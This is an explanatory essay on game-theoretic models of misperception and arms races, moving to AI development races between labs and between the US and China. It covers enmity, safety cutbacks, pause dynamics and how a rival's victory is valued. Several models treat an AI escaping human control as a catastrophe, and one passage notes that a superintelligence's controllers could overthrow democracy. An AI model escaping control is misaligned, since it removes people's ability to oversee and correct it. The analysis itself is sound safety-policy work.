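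One of Stein's examples is the crisis between the United States and Japan in 1940–41. Following an earlier study of crises, he treats both governments as preferring war to compromise, so each would stand firm whatever the other did. The war may have surprised them both, but neither would have acted differently had it understood the other better. Stein makes a similar point about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The strength of the American reaction surprised Moscow, but he thinks the Soviets decided to invade because of regional politics, and almost certainly not because of how they expected the West to respond.

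So only the security seeker and the conditionally principled player, of the types described earlier, need to know whom they are facing. Stein adds another type that needs to know, the opportunist, who builds if the other side will hold back and otherwise holds back. A government might behave like this in a crisis if it wanted to get its way but dreaded a war.

### How a mistake can cause a conflict or prevent one

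Take the stag hunt used earlier, and suppose A is wrong about a single number. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −1, 0.5 (A thinks 1.5) |
| **A builds** | 0.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

B would get only 0.5 from building alone, so it is a security seeker. A thinks B would get 1.5, so A expects B to build whatever A does, and builds too. B predicts this and also builds. Both get 0, when they could have had 1 each if neither had built.

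The next game is known as chicken. Both sides are opportunists, because a mutual race is the worst outcome for each of them.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **A builds** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 (A thinks 0.8) |

If both sides know the real payoffs, each may build in the hope that the other will give way. In one equilibrium each builds half the time, so they collide one time in four. Suppose instead that A wrongly thinks B would get 0.8 from a collision, which is more than the 0.5 B would get by giving way. A concludes that B is certain to build and holds back. A's mistake prevents a collision, but A loses the chance of a better result.

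A's mistake hurts B in the stag hunt, so B should do all it can to correct it, but in chicken B benefits from the mistake and has reason to encourage it. Stein concludes that players who hide their preferences usually do so where a successful deception would prevent a conflict. If A suspects a bluff and builds, however, the deception fails and both sides get 0.

In Stein's account, Soviet mistakes about the United States started the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and may have helped to end it. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba because it expected the United States to accept them. It then withdrew them because it thought the United States was ready to attack. Stein assumes for the sake of argument that the Americans were in fact unwilling to go to war, which would make this second belief a mistake too.

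He groups the decision to send the missiles with North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 and perhaps Germany's view of Britain in July 1914. In each case an opportunist expected the other side to give way, but it fought back. So a state that would have matched its rival's restraint can end up in a conflict either because it looks hostile or because it looks weak.

Stein even counts Neville Chamberlain's misjudgement of Hitler at Munich as a mistake that avoided a war. But war came less than a year later, and Germany was stronger by then, so whether a mistake prevented a conflict can depend on how long a period one considers.

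Stein identifies one dangerous combination in which both sides are wrong about each other. One side will build whatever happens, the other's choice depends on what it expects, and each assumes the other is like itself. The determined side sees no reason to make its determination clear, because it thinks its rival has already decided to build. The rival thinks it can still gain by moving first, and when it tries, this looks to the determined side like proof that the rival had already decided.

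Stein also criticises scholars for studying only crises that ended in war, because this turns up plenty of mistakes but misses the crises in which a mistake helped to keep the peace. The common view that misunderstanding causes war assumes that the two sides would have cooperated if they had understood each other. If their real aims conflict, better understanding might lead them to fight.

### Motives and means

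Levy objected that Stein's payoffs do not separate intentions from capabilities, although Stein claims to analyse beliefs about intentions. In the stag hunt above, A might overrate B's gain from building alone because it thinks B wants conquest, or because it thinks B's weapons would win a quick victory. The outcome is the same, but to correct the mistake A needs to learn more about B's leaders in the first case and about B's weapons in the second.

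In the book, Stein acknowledges that preferences reflect capabilities and shows how hard the two are to separate in practice. In the mid-1950s American analysts had good evidence of how fast the Soviet Union could produce bombers. They assumed that it would produce as many as possible, and so predicted that the United States would soon fall behind. Soviet production fell far short of this forecast, and of similar forecasts about missiles made after the launch of Sputnik in 1957. Both sets of forecasts were about capabilities, but they were wrong because of an assumption about Soviet intentions.

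Levy also questions how much follows from Stein's claim that misperception causes conflict only in a "narrowly circumscribed range of situations". The range may be narrow in theory, but those situations could still arise often. Stag hunts and games of chicken, for example, may make up a large share of real crises even though they are a small share of all possible games.

It can also be hard to decide whether a belief was wrong, because acting on it can change the rival. For example, A might wrongly think that B is peaceful and make friendly gestures that calm B until it really is peaceful. Or A might rightly think that B is peaceful and neglect its own defences, which tempts B to attack. Someone who judged A by later events would misjudge both beliefs. Levy therefore insists that analysts fix the date at which they compare a belief with the facts.

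### The trust threshold

In Stein's examples, A is usually certain about B, rightly or wrongly, but governments are more often unsure. Acemoglu and Wolitzky calculate how much mistrust a security seeker can have and still choose restraint.

Let *m* be its mistrust, the probability it gives to the rival being hostile. As before, mutual restraint is worth 1 and a mutual race 0. Building alone is worth *g*, which is less than 1, and holding back alone is worth −*l*. If a peaceful rival would hold back, the security seeker can expect:

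- (1 − *m*) − *ml* if it holds back
- (1 − *m*)*g* if it builds

Holding back is at least as good if (1 − *m*)(1 − *g*) ≥ *ml*, which rearranges to

*m* ≤ 1 / (1 + *l*/(1 − *g*)).

With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, the threshold is one third. The fraction *l*/(1 − *g*) is the ratio of two regrets. The first, *l*, is what a side loses by holding back instead of building against a hostile rival. The second, 1 − *g*, is what it loses by building instead of holding back against a peaceful one. If building alone were worth 0.9, the second regret would be only 0.1, and the threshold would fall to 9%. If building alone were worth nothing, the threshold would rise to 50%.

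A mutual race is always an equilibrium, and it is the only one when mistrust is above the threshold. Below the threshold, restraint is also an equilibrium, so it is possible but not guaranteed.

Mistrust on one side is enough to cause a race, because both sides have to be below the threshold to avoid one. Suppose everyone knows that A is peaceful, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is hostile. A will build. B knows about A's suspicion and can predict that A will build, so B builds as well, even though it trusts A's motives. If B did not know about the suspicion, it would hold back, and A would catch it unprepared. A government that wants to avoid a race therefore has to care about its own reputation, even if it has no doubts about its rival.

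### What each mistake costs

The same payoffs give the loss from each of the two errors. Suppose each side is in fact only 10% likely to be hostile. If security seekers hold back, each can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If mutual fear leads them to race, each gets 0, so the needless race lowers each one's expected payoff by 0.8.

If a rival is 60% likely to be hostile and one side trusts it anyway, that side's expected payoff is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. If it built instead, its expected payoff would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2. Misplaced trust therefore lowers its expected payoff by 0.4, half as much as the needless race does.

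These losses depend on how a peaceful rival reacts. The figure of 0.2 assumes that the rival doesn't see the building coming. If the rival would have built too, racing would yield 0 and misplaced trust would lose a side only 0.2. In the other example, a side that was needlessly afraid but caught its peaceful rivals by surprise would have an expected payoff of 0.45. Its fear would then reduce its payoff by 0.35, and its rivals would bear much of the damage.

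Other payoffs can reverse which error is worse.

| Payoff for holding back alone | Payoff for a mutual race | Cost of a needless race (rival 10% likely to be hostile) | Cost of misplaced trust (rival 60% likely to be hostile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| −3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| −1 | −0.9 | 1.7 | None: trust is better by 0.14 |

Misplaced trust becomes much the worse of the two mistakes if being the only side to hold back is three times as bad, but it is not a mistake if a mutual race would be almost as bad as holding back alone.

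### A single false alarm

So far both sides have chosen at the same time, but in practice one side often moves first and the other reacts to what it thinks it saw. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model this by having A choose first and B then receive a report of A's choice. The report is always correct when A builds, but when A shows restraint it sometimes wrongly indicates building.

Suppose B's mistrust is 10% and B misreads restraint 10% of the time. If B expects peaceful rivals to hold back, one hostile-looking report raises its mistrust to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53%. That is well above the threshold of one third, so B builds, even though nearly half of such reports would come from a rival that had held back.

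Since poor intelligence deserves less weight, B ignores alarms once its misreading rate exceeds about 22%. A peaceful A is therefore most likely to provoke B when B's intelligence is just good enough to act on. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit this effect to the political scientist James Fearon. But if B ignores alarms, a hostile A will catch it unprepared.

Taking turns also has the advantage of removing A's temptation to exploit a peaceful rival. If A builds first, B will see it and build too, so A gains nothing. With a 10% misreading rate, A can hold back as long as its mistrust is no more than 44%, compared with 33% when both sides move at once. Below 44%, a mutual race is no longer an equilibrium, because A can usually escape it by visibly holding back.

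The advantage disappears once the misreading rate passes *g*/(1 + *l*), or 25% with these payoffs, because A is then too likely to provoke B by accident. Small steps like those Osgood recommended therefore depend on the rival seeing them clearly.

### Learning, traps and cycles

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show how hidden misreadings can trap two peaceful states in conflict. In their model, two sides play this game repeatedly and take turns moving first.

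Suppose mistrust starts at 10% on each side and the misreading rate is 5%. The side moving first will then hold back if its mistrust is below 47%. If misreadings are hidden, a single one in the first round has the following effects:

1. A holds back, but B thinks A has built. B's mistrust jumps from 10% to 69%.
2. It is B's turn to move first, and B builds. A cannot tell whether B is hostile, has misread A's last move, or is holding back in a way that A has misread. A's mistrust rises to 53%.
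3. A now moves first, and builds. B learns nothing from this, because it expected even a peaceful A to build by now.
4. Both sides build in every later round.

One in twenty pairs of security seekers would fall into this trap in the first round. They would escape it if A knew about B's misreading. A would then attribute B's building in round 2 to an error, keep its mistrust at 10%, and hold back again in round 3, when B would have a 95% chance of reading A correctly. Since a hostile state never looks restrained in this model, one correct reading would convince B that A is peaceful. Two security seekers who can see each other's misreadings therefore eventually reach lasting peace.

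Misreadings can damage trust more when they are rarer, because neither side suspects that one has occurred. If the misreading rate were 10% instead of 5%, A's mistrust in step 2 would rise only to 37%, below the 44% threshold for that rate. A would then hold back again, giving B another chance to read A correctly.

The result suggests that governments should tell each other how they have interpreted a military exercise or a new weapon. But in the model each side sees the other's interpretation directly, whereas a real government has to rely on what its rival says. A hostile state could build weapons and then claim it was only reacting to a false alarm.

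Sometimes a message causes alarm because it reaches people it was not meant for. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite a study of Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio, whose nationalist programmes were made for listeners in Serbia. These villages voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties. The study supports the idea that distrust contributes to conflict, though it does not test the repeated game.

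In another version of the model, conflict need not be permanent because each side is a succession of leaders who know only the latest move they have seen. A leader who sees a rival building does not know how long the conflict has lasted or who started it. The more time the two sides have had to stumble into conflict, the less the conflict reveals about their motives. Eventually a peaceful leader decides that an old accident is a good enough explanation and holds back, and peace returns until the next misreading.

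The table shows what this implies for two security seekers with the payoffs and initial mistrust used above.

| Misreading rate | A fresh start comes every | Share of rounds in which at least one side builds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 rounds | 14.5% |
| 5% | 3 rounds | 9.7% |
| 1% | 12 rounds | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 118 rounds | 5.7% |

Cutting misreadings from one in a hundred to one in a thousand barely reduces the amount of conflict. Accidents become rarer, but each one looks more like proof of hostility, so the sides take longer to forgive it. This is one reason Acemoglu and Wolitzky reject Kydd's prediction that conflicts between security seekers will become rare as information improves.

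Their historical example is Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought repeated civil wars between 1851 and 1902. After four calmer decades, the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948 set off riots in Bogotá. Conservatives took the riots for a Liberal move against them, and their response helped turn the violence into a long civil war. The parties agreed to share power in 1957. Hard-liners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez arranged the deal, so softer aims on the two sides do not explain it.

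The stops and starts fit the model, but that does not show that short memories caused them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky themselves mention another motive for the fighting in the 1940s, the Conservatives' fear that the Liberals would soon be popular enough to exclude them from power for good. That fear would have been a reason to fight even if neither side had misread the other.

### Beliefs that help by being wrong

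Two rivals can sometimes do better if both are too trusting. Suppose each is really 40% likely to be hostile. Security seekers who knew this would race, because 40% is above the threshold of one third, and they would get 0. If they wrongly put the chance at 20%, they could hold back, and each would expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. With these payoffs, this shared mistake can help whenever the true chance of hostility is between one third and one half.

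Such a belief looks unlikely to last. If one side corrected its belief while its rivals kept theirs, it could build and expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Each side therefore seems to gain by becoming more realistic, and that would bring back the race.

Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, explain how a false belief could survive this pressure. They give each player a bias, which is a rule that turns the rival's real behaviour into the behaviour the player perceives. Each player then makes its best reply to what it perceives. The pair of biases is stable if neither player would gain from a different one after its rival had adjusted to the change. The false belief survives mainly because of this adjustment. If peaceful rivals notice that a side has given up its false belief, they will expect it to build, so they will build too, and that side will get 0 instead of 0.2.

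The biases Heller and Winter describe are about what a rival does, while the example above is about what a rival wants. The mechanism is similar because in both cases a player's belief is useful for its effect on somebody else.

They illustrate it with two shops at opposite ends of a street. In the ordinary equilibrium, each charges 1 and makes a profit of 0.5. Suppose instead that each charges 2 but thinks the other is charging 3. A price of 2 is the best reply to a price of 3, so neither wants to change, and each makes a profit of 1. Their optimism is stable because each shop also overestimates the other's price cuts. If one cuts its price to 1.5, the other thinks the cut is twice as large, from 3 to 2, and responds by charging 1.5 as well, so the cut gains nothing. If the other shop still believed the price was 3, it would keep charging 2, and its rival could profit by undercutting it.

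If one shop's optimism is further from the truth than the other's, both may still earn more than they would with accurate beliefs, but the more optimistic shop earns less than its rival.

False beliefs cannot help in a simple prisoner's dilemma, because each side builds regardless of what it believes about the other. Heller and Winter show that cooperation becomes possible if the players can also withdraw, which gives both of them 0. In their example, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each player, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 11. Suppose each player thinks that a rival who means to cooperate is about to withdraw. Cooperating then seems as good as any other choice, since every choice would bring 0. Each player still recognises defection and punishes it, so neither can get the 11. It is therefore logically possible for false beliefs to sustain cooperation, though it is hard to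 think of a government with this bias.

In games like chicken, wishful thinking helps the player who has it and hurts the other. A state that is convinced its rival will give way builds without hesitation. If the rival sees this conviction and has accurate beliefs, it gives way, which leaves the deluded state with a payoff of 1.5 and the realist with 0.5. Heller and Winter prove that every game has an equilibrium in which one player keeps a fixed belief and the other adjusts to it. The player with the fixed belief does at least as well as in any ordinary equilibrium. But if both states in chicken are equally convinced that the other will give way, both build and they collide.

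Stubbornness can also preserve a bad outcome. Two states in a stag hunt may each be sure that the other will build, and ignore any sign that it is about to stop. Neither would then gain by becoming more open-minded alone, because the other would not notice its restraint.

There is little direct evidence that governments hold false beliefs for these reasons. Heller and Winter suggest two examples, the Bush administration's confidence that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and the gap between Israeli and American assessments of Iran's nuclear intentions, but they admit that both have other explanations. They also cite experiments in which people cooperated more in games resembling the price competition than in games resembling chicken, as their theory predicts. They propose testing the theory more directly by asking players what they expect from their own opponent and from a stranger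 in the same role. If beliefs serve a strategic purpose, the guesses about the stranger should be more accurate.

A useful false belief has to be visible to the rival and hard for its holder to abandon. Heller and Winter think an ideology, a trusting personality or a habit of reading one-sided news might meet both conditions. A government cannot decide to believe something it knows to be false, but their model also covers a realist who chooses a biased agent to act for him. For example, a realistic leader might appoint someone known to be an optimist to run relations with a rival, and leave the decisions to him. If the rival didn't know the appointee was an optimist, or thought the leader would overrule him, the appointment would bring the risks of trusting too much without the benefit.

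## How beliefs about a rival affect safety in technology races

In the games so far, a mutual race has had a fixed payoff. When the technology is dangerous, the payoff also depends on how careful the racers are, and they may be less careful if they think a rival is about to overtake them. A laboratory that skips a month of tests may win the race, but if its new pathogen escapes or its AI system goes out of control, everyone may suffer.

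A side in such a race has to predict whether its rival will build and also make a judgement about values. It takes extra risks to stop the rival from winning, so it needs to decide how bad that victory would be if nothing went wrong.

### Capability, safety and enmity

Much of the formal work on this problem builds on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), which appeared in a journal in 2016. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI:

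- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ (mu).
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works properly with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works.

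Armstrong and colleagues call the value gap "enmity" (*e*). It measures how much worse a team judges a rival's safe victory to be than its own. At an enmity of 0.2, the rival's safe victory is worth 0.8 to the team. At 1, it is as bad as a disaster. They leave out values above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

Suppose two teams both know that the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than the laggard's. The laggard can overtake only if its safety is more than 0.3 below the leader's.

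1. If the leader chooses full safety, the laggard can win with a safety level of just under 0.7, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.7. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e*.
2. If the laggard's enmity is 0.3 or less, it has no reason to overtake, so the leader can afford full safety.
3. If the laggard's enmity is 0.9, it would get only 0.1 from the leader's victory, so it would overtake. To prevent this, the leader must cut its own safety to 0.33, where overtaking no longer pays. The chance of disaster is then 67%.

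In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the laggard's, so the leader has to know how much its rival dreads the leader's victory. If the laggard's enmity is actually 0.3 and the leader thinks it is 0.9, the leader will run a 67% risk of disaster to prevent a challenge that the laggard would not have made. The mistake is in a second-order belief, since the leader is wrong about what its rival thinks of it.

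Lower enmity reduces the risk in this model, or at least never increases it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging their projects.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Knowledge of capabilities has a less obvious effect. The table applies their formulas to two teams with μ = 1.

| Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both teams know both |
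|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability will take big risks if it is weak, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Even teams that hardly mind losing do this, since slowing down may let a weaker and more reckless team win. If every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes from close races.

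Whether it is riskier for teams to know only their own capability or to know each other's as well depends on their enmity and on how much capability matters compared with cutting corners (μ). With an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. With an enmity of 0.1 and μ = 1, the risk is much lower if both teams know both.

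In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so how much a lead matters depends on the race's "decisiveness". If one side's score is 0.1 higher, its chance of winning is 62% at a decisiveness of 5 and more than 99% at 50. In the paper's simulations of a race with an enmity of 0.9, open information was safer than private information when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

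They think decisiveness is usually low in the early stages of research, when nobody knows which approach will work. This suggests that rivals should be open about their capabilities early on and more secretive near the end. The advice is awkward to follow because trust matters most in the final stage, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

### Overestimating a rival

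A side that overestimates its rival's capability may put too much into speed and too little into safety, a point Emery-Xu and colleagues credit to earlier work by Stafford and others. In the two-team example with an enmity of 0.5, a leader that knows it is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8. If it wrongly thinks it is only 0.1 ahead, it chooses 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster from 20% to 80%, even though it would have won at either safety level.

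Their historical example is the American fear of a "missile gap". In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States sped up its own programme, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that an overestimate can drive a race, but it fits the safety model less well because the main danger was what the finished missiles might do in a war.

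Overestimating a rival can also make a race safer, because a laggard that thinks the leader is out of reach may give up and concentrate on safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the laggard's response depends partly on how hostile the two sides are. If they are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners to try to get ahead. So even a leader that knows exactly how far behind its rival is may not know whether the rival will cut corners, because that depends partly on how the rival views the leader.

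A state also has to judge how much its rival fears a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may fear disasters more than autocracies do, because there is evidence that they try harder to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners on safety. The democracy would reason the same way if it were wrong and its rival were just as careful.

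### When racing is worth the risk

Several later models are about when two sides would choose to race at all. Their results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how good victory would be and how bad disaster would be.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race: the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions also make racing extremely dangerous. Like Rendall and colleagues, they warn of war and of loss of control over the AI, which would be catastrophic if the AI could defeat any army. They add that even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's democracy.

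They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race. Because the payoffs are only illustrative, the 89% threshold is not an estimate of how much mistrust real states could tolerate.

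Katzke and Futerman also show how a state could decide to race despite the danger. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of an AI if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it builds, because 10% is the smaller risk.

That conclusion depends on how bad Chinese dominance would be. Suppose the present situation and a safe American victory are each worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and Chinese AI would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. The United States should then hold back if it values a safe Chinese victory at more than about 0.56.

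The value gap is also central to RAND's model. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from 50% to *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

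(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The expected gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the expected loss from accelerating is below 1.2, both countries accelerate. If it is higher, the game becomes a stag hunt, where both can keep to the normal pace if they trust each other. If coming second were worth 7 instead of 4, the gain would fall to 0.6, and a much smaller risk would be enough to make restraint possible.

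Even then, each country will accelerate if it expects the other to. The model assumes that one accelerating country exposes both to the full risk, so the second adds none by joining in. This makes races harder to avoid than if each reckless project added to the danger.

In a version with many rounds, countries also earn returns from ordinary AI progress. If these returns are higher at the normal pace, they can make restraint worthwhile, especially when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

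Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on the benefits and the risks. If they disagree, one country's optimism could be enough to cause a race. Suppose the expected gain is 1.2, but the United States puts the expected harm at 2 and China puts it at 0.5. China will accelerate whatever the United States does. If the United States knows this, it will accelerate too, even though it thinks the harm outweighs the gain.

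### Four regions

Katzke and Futerman and Abraham and colleagues both model the two sides as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one to be ahead, and they allow a disaster to be much worse than defeat. Each state either pauses, which removes the danger, or races, which gives its AI a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The outcome depends on four quantities:

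- **The capability gap** is how far ahead the leader is.
- **The winner's advantage**, *W*, is the value gap again. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*.
- **The cost of lost control**, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. It can be far above 1.
- **Technological uncertainty**, σ (sigma), makes the result depend less on who is ahead.

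The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, both states may pause or both may race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this region "Trust", the region where both are certain to race "Preemption", and the one where both are certain to pause "Safe Harmony".

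A large lead creates a fourth region, "Subversion". Suppose *W* is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. Both states race if *C* is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. In between, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because this is its best chance to overtake. Reassuring the laggard that the leader will pause would not help, because the laggard already expects the pause and takes advantage of it.

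Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, though, one side always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins. The model does not cover the possibility that superintelligence never arrives, which could change the result.

They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would move the world towards the regions where pausing is stable. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the 2023 open letter in which over 30,000 people called for a six-month pause, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have since founded. Most of this evidence comes from the United States, Britain and their allies. A stable pause also depends on how Chinese leaders see the danger, but in the model *C* is a single number on which both sides agree.

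### Restraint between companies

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the most recent of these models. It concerns two profit-seeking companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can change how fast it develops AI at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. There is a risk of disaster whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research does.

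A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a rate β as its rival's capability increases. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed.

- If both companies race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the risk of disaster is lower than this, they cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- If one company paces while its rival races regardless, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. If the risk is higher than this, always racing is no longer stable, but pacing is.
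- If the risk is between the two, either outcome is possible.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If β rises to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls to 0.25. The companies can therefore sustain restraint at a lower level of risk when each one's progress harms the other more, because they gain less from a race in which they stay level. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, greater enmity only reduces safety, because a single winner takes the prize.

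Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a company's internal models become visible only on release, the company can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle region, with an upper limit on the risk, pacing then lasts only if the delay before the rival sees the models is short enough.

The four models of whether to race compare as follows.

| Model | Main assumption | When mutual restraint can be stable |
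|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | The dangers of a race outweigh the gain from winning it | When each side trusts the other enough |
| Abraham and colleagues | Both sides agree on the benefits and the risks | When the shared risk exceeds the expected gain from accelerating alone |
| Roussel and colleagues | A disaster can be much worse than defeat | When the cost of lost control is high enough for both sides |
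| Fudenberg and Koh | Companies care only about profit and can respond to each other | When the risk of disaster exceeds the growth both would gain by racing |

### How the value gap can decide the matter

A simpler example shows how much can depend on the judgement of a rival's values. Let a side's own safe victory be worth 1, its rival's safe victory *v*, and a disaster 0. If the side holds back, there is a 10% chance of disaster, and if there is no disaster, it has a 30% chance of winning. If it races, the chance of disaster rises to 25% and its chance of winning to 70%. Its expected payoffs are:

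- racing: 0.75 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) = 0.525 + 0.225*v*
- holding back: 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7*v*) = 0.27 + 0.63*v*

Racing is better only if *v* is below about 0.63, which means a value gap of more than 0.37.

| Value of the rival's safe victory (*v*) | Racing | Holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Two advisers could agree on every probability and still recommend opposite policies because one puts *v* at 0.5 and the other at 0.8. Misjudging *v* in either direction can leave a side worse off. If the true value is 0.8 but a side assumes 0.3, it races and loses about 0.07, and if the true value is 0.3 but it assumes 0.8, it holds back and loses about 0.13.

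The threshold also depends on how much racing raises the chances of disaster and of winning. If racing raised the chance of disaster to 40%, it would be worthwhile only if *v* were below 0.33. If it raised the chance of winning to only 40%, the threshold would be 0.17. If the rival matched every step, so that the chance of winning stayed at 30%, racing would be worse than not racing at any *v* above 0.

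A side that is unsure of *v* should use the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the rival's victory would be worth 0.9, and a 10% chance that it would be worth −3, perhaps because the rival would set up a permanent and cruel tyranny. The average is 0.51, so the side should race. This is a numerical version of the worst-case argument for assuming hostility, and it depends heavily on the −3. If the worst outcome were only as bad as a disaster, which is worth 0, the average would be 0.81 and the side should hold back.

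The rival is making the same judgement about its opponent. Katzke and Futerman point out that American calls for "robust military superiority" give China and Russia good reason to fear an American victory. If such calls lower the value China puts on that victory from 0.7 to 0.5, and China faces odds like those in the example, they could lead China to race when it would otherwise have held back.

### How bad a Chinese victory would be

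For Americans deciding whether to race, *v* is the value of a world in which China builds superintelligence first and keeps it under control. People disagree about whether that world would be far worse or only a little worse than one in which the United States won.

Those who think Chinese dominance would be far worse than American dominance point to how the Communist Party governs. It censors criticism, has detained Uyghurs on a huge scale, and has let Xi Jinping concentrate power. If AI meant the party no longer needed people to carry out its orders, as Amodei has warned, its rule could become permanent. Some advocates of an American project contrast this with the checks and balances in the US constitution. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race, agree that a world dominated by a liberal and democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia.

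This evidence says less about how China would treat other countries, though a decisive advantage could bring them under its control too.

Other parts of China's record support the case for a smaller gap. Most people in China live ordinary lives, and the country has lifted hundreds of millions out of poverty and has not fought a major war since 1979. The gap would also be smaller if most of what matters about the future is whether humanity survives and becomes rich, which could happen under either government. But China and America both built their records while other powers could resist them, and superintelligence might remove that restraint.

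A safe American victory might also be worth less than it seems. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled an American superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, and democracy would depend on their goodwill. A race makes this more likely, because the winner has to work fast and in secret. If racing reduced the value of a safe American victory from 1 to 0.8, the threshold in the example would fall from 0.63 to 0.37. Someone who valued a Chinese victory at 0.5 would then favour holding back.

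A different argument is that China might be better at keeping AI under control. This is about the chance of disaster rather than *v*, so someone can accept it and still think a safe Chinese victory would be terrible. Suppose AI built by the United States had a 40% chance of causing a disaster and AI built by China had a 10% chance. Anyone who put *v* above 0.67 (0.6 divided by 0.9) would then judge a Chinese victory better overall.

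The argument starts from the same view of the Communist Party as the case for a large gap. A party determined to keep power has good reason to fear an AI that could take that power away, and it can stop a company without winning a vote or a lawsuit. Supporters point out that China has turned down advanced American chips and publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI, even though both could slow its AI industry. American companies, by contrast, ignored the 2023 call for a pause.

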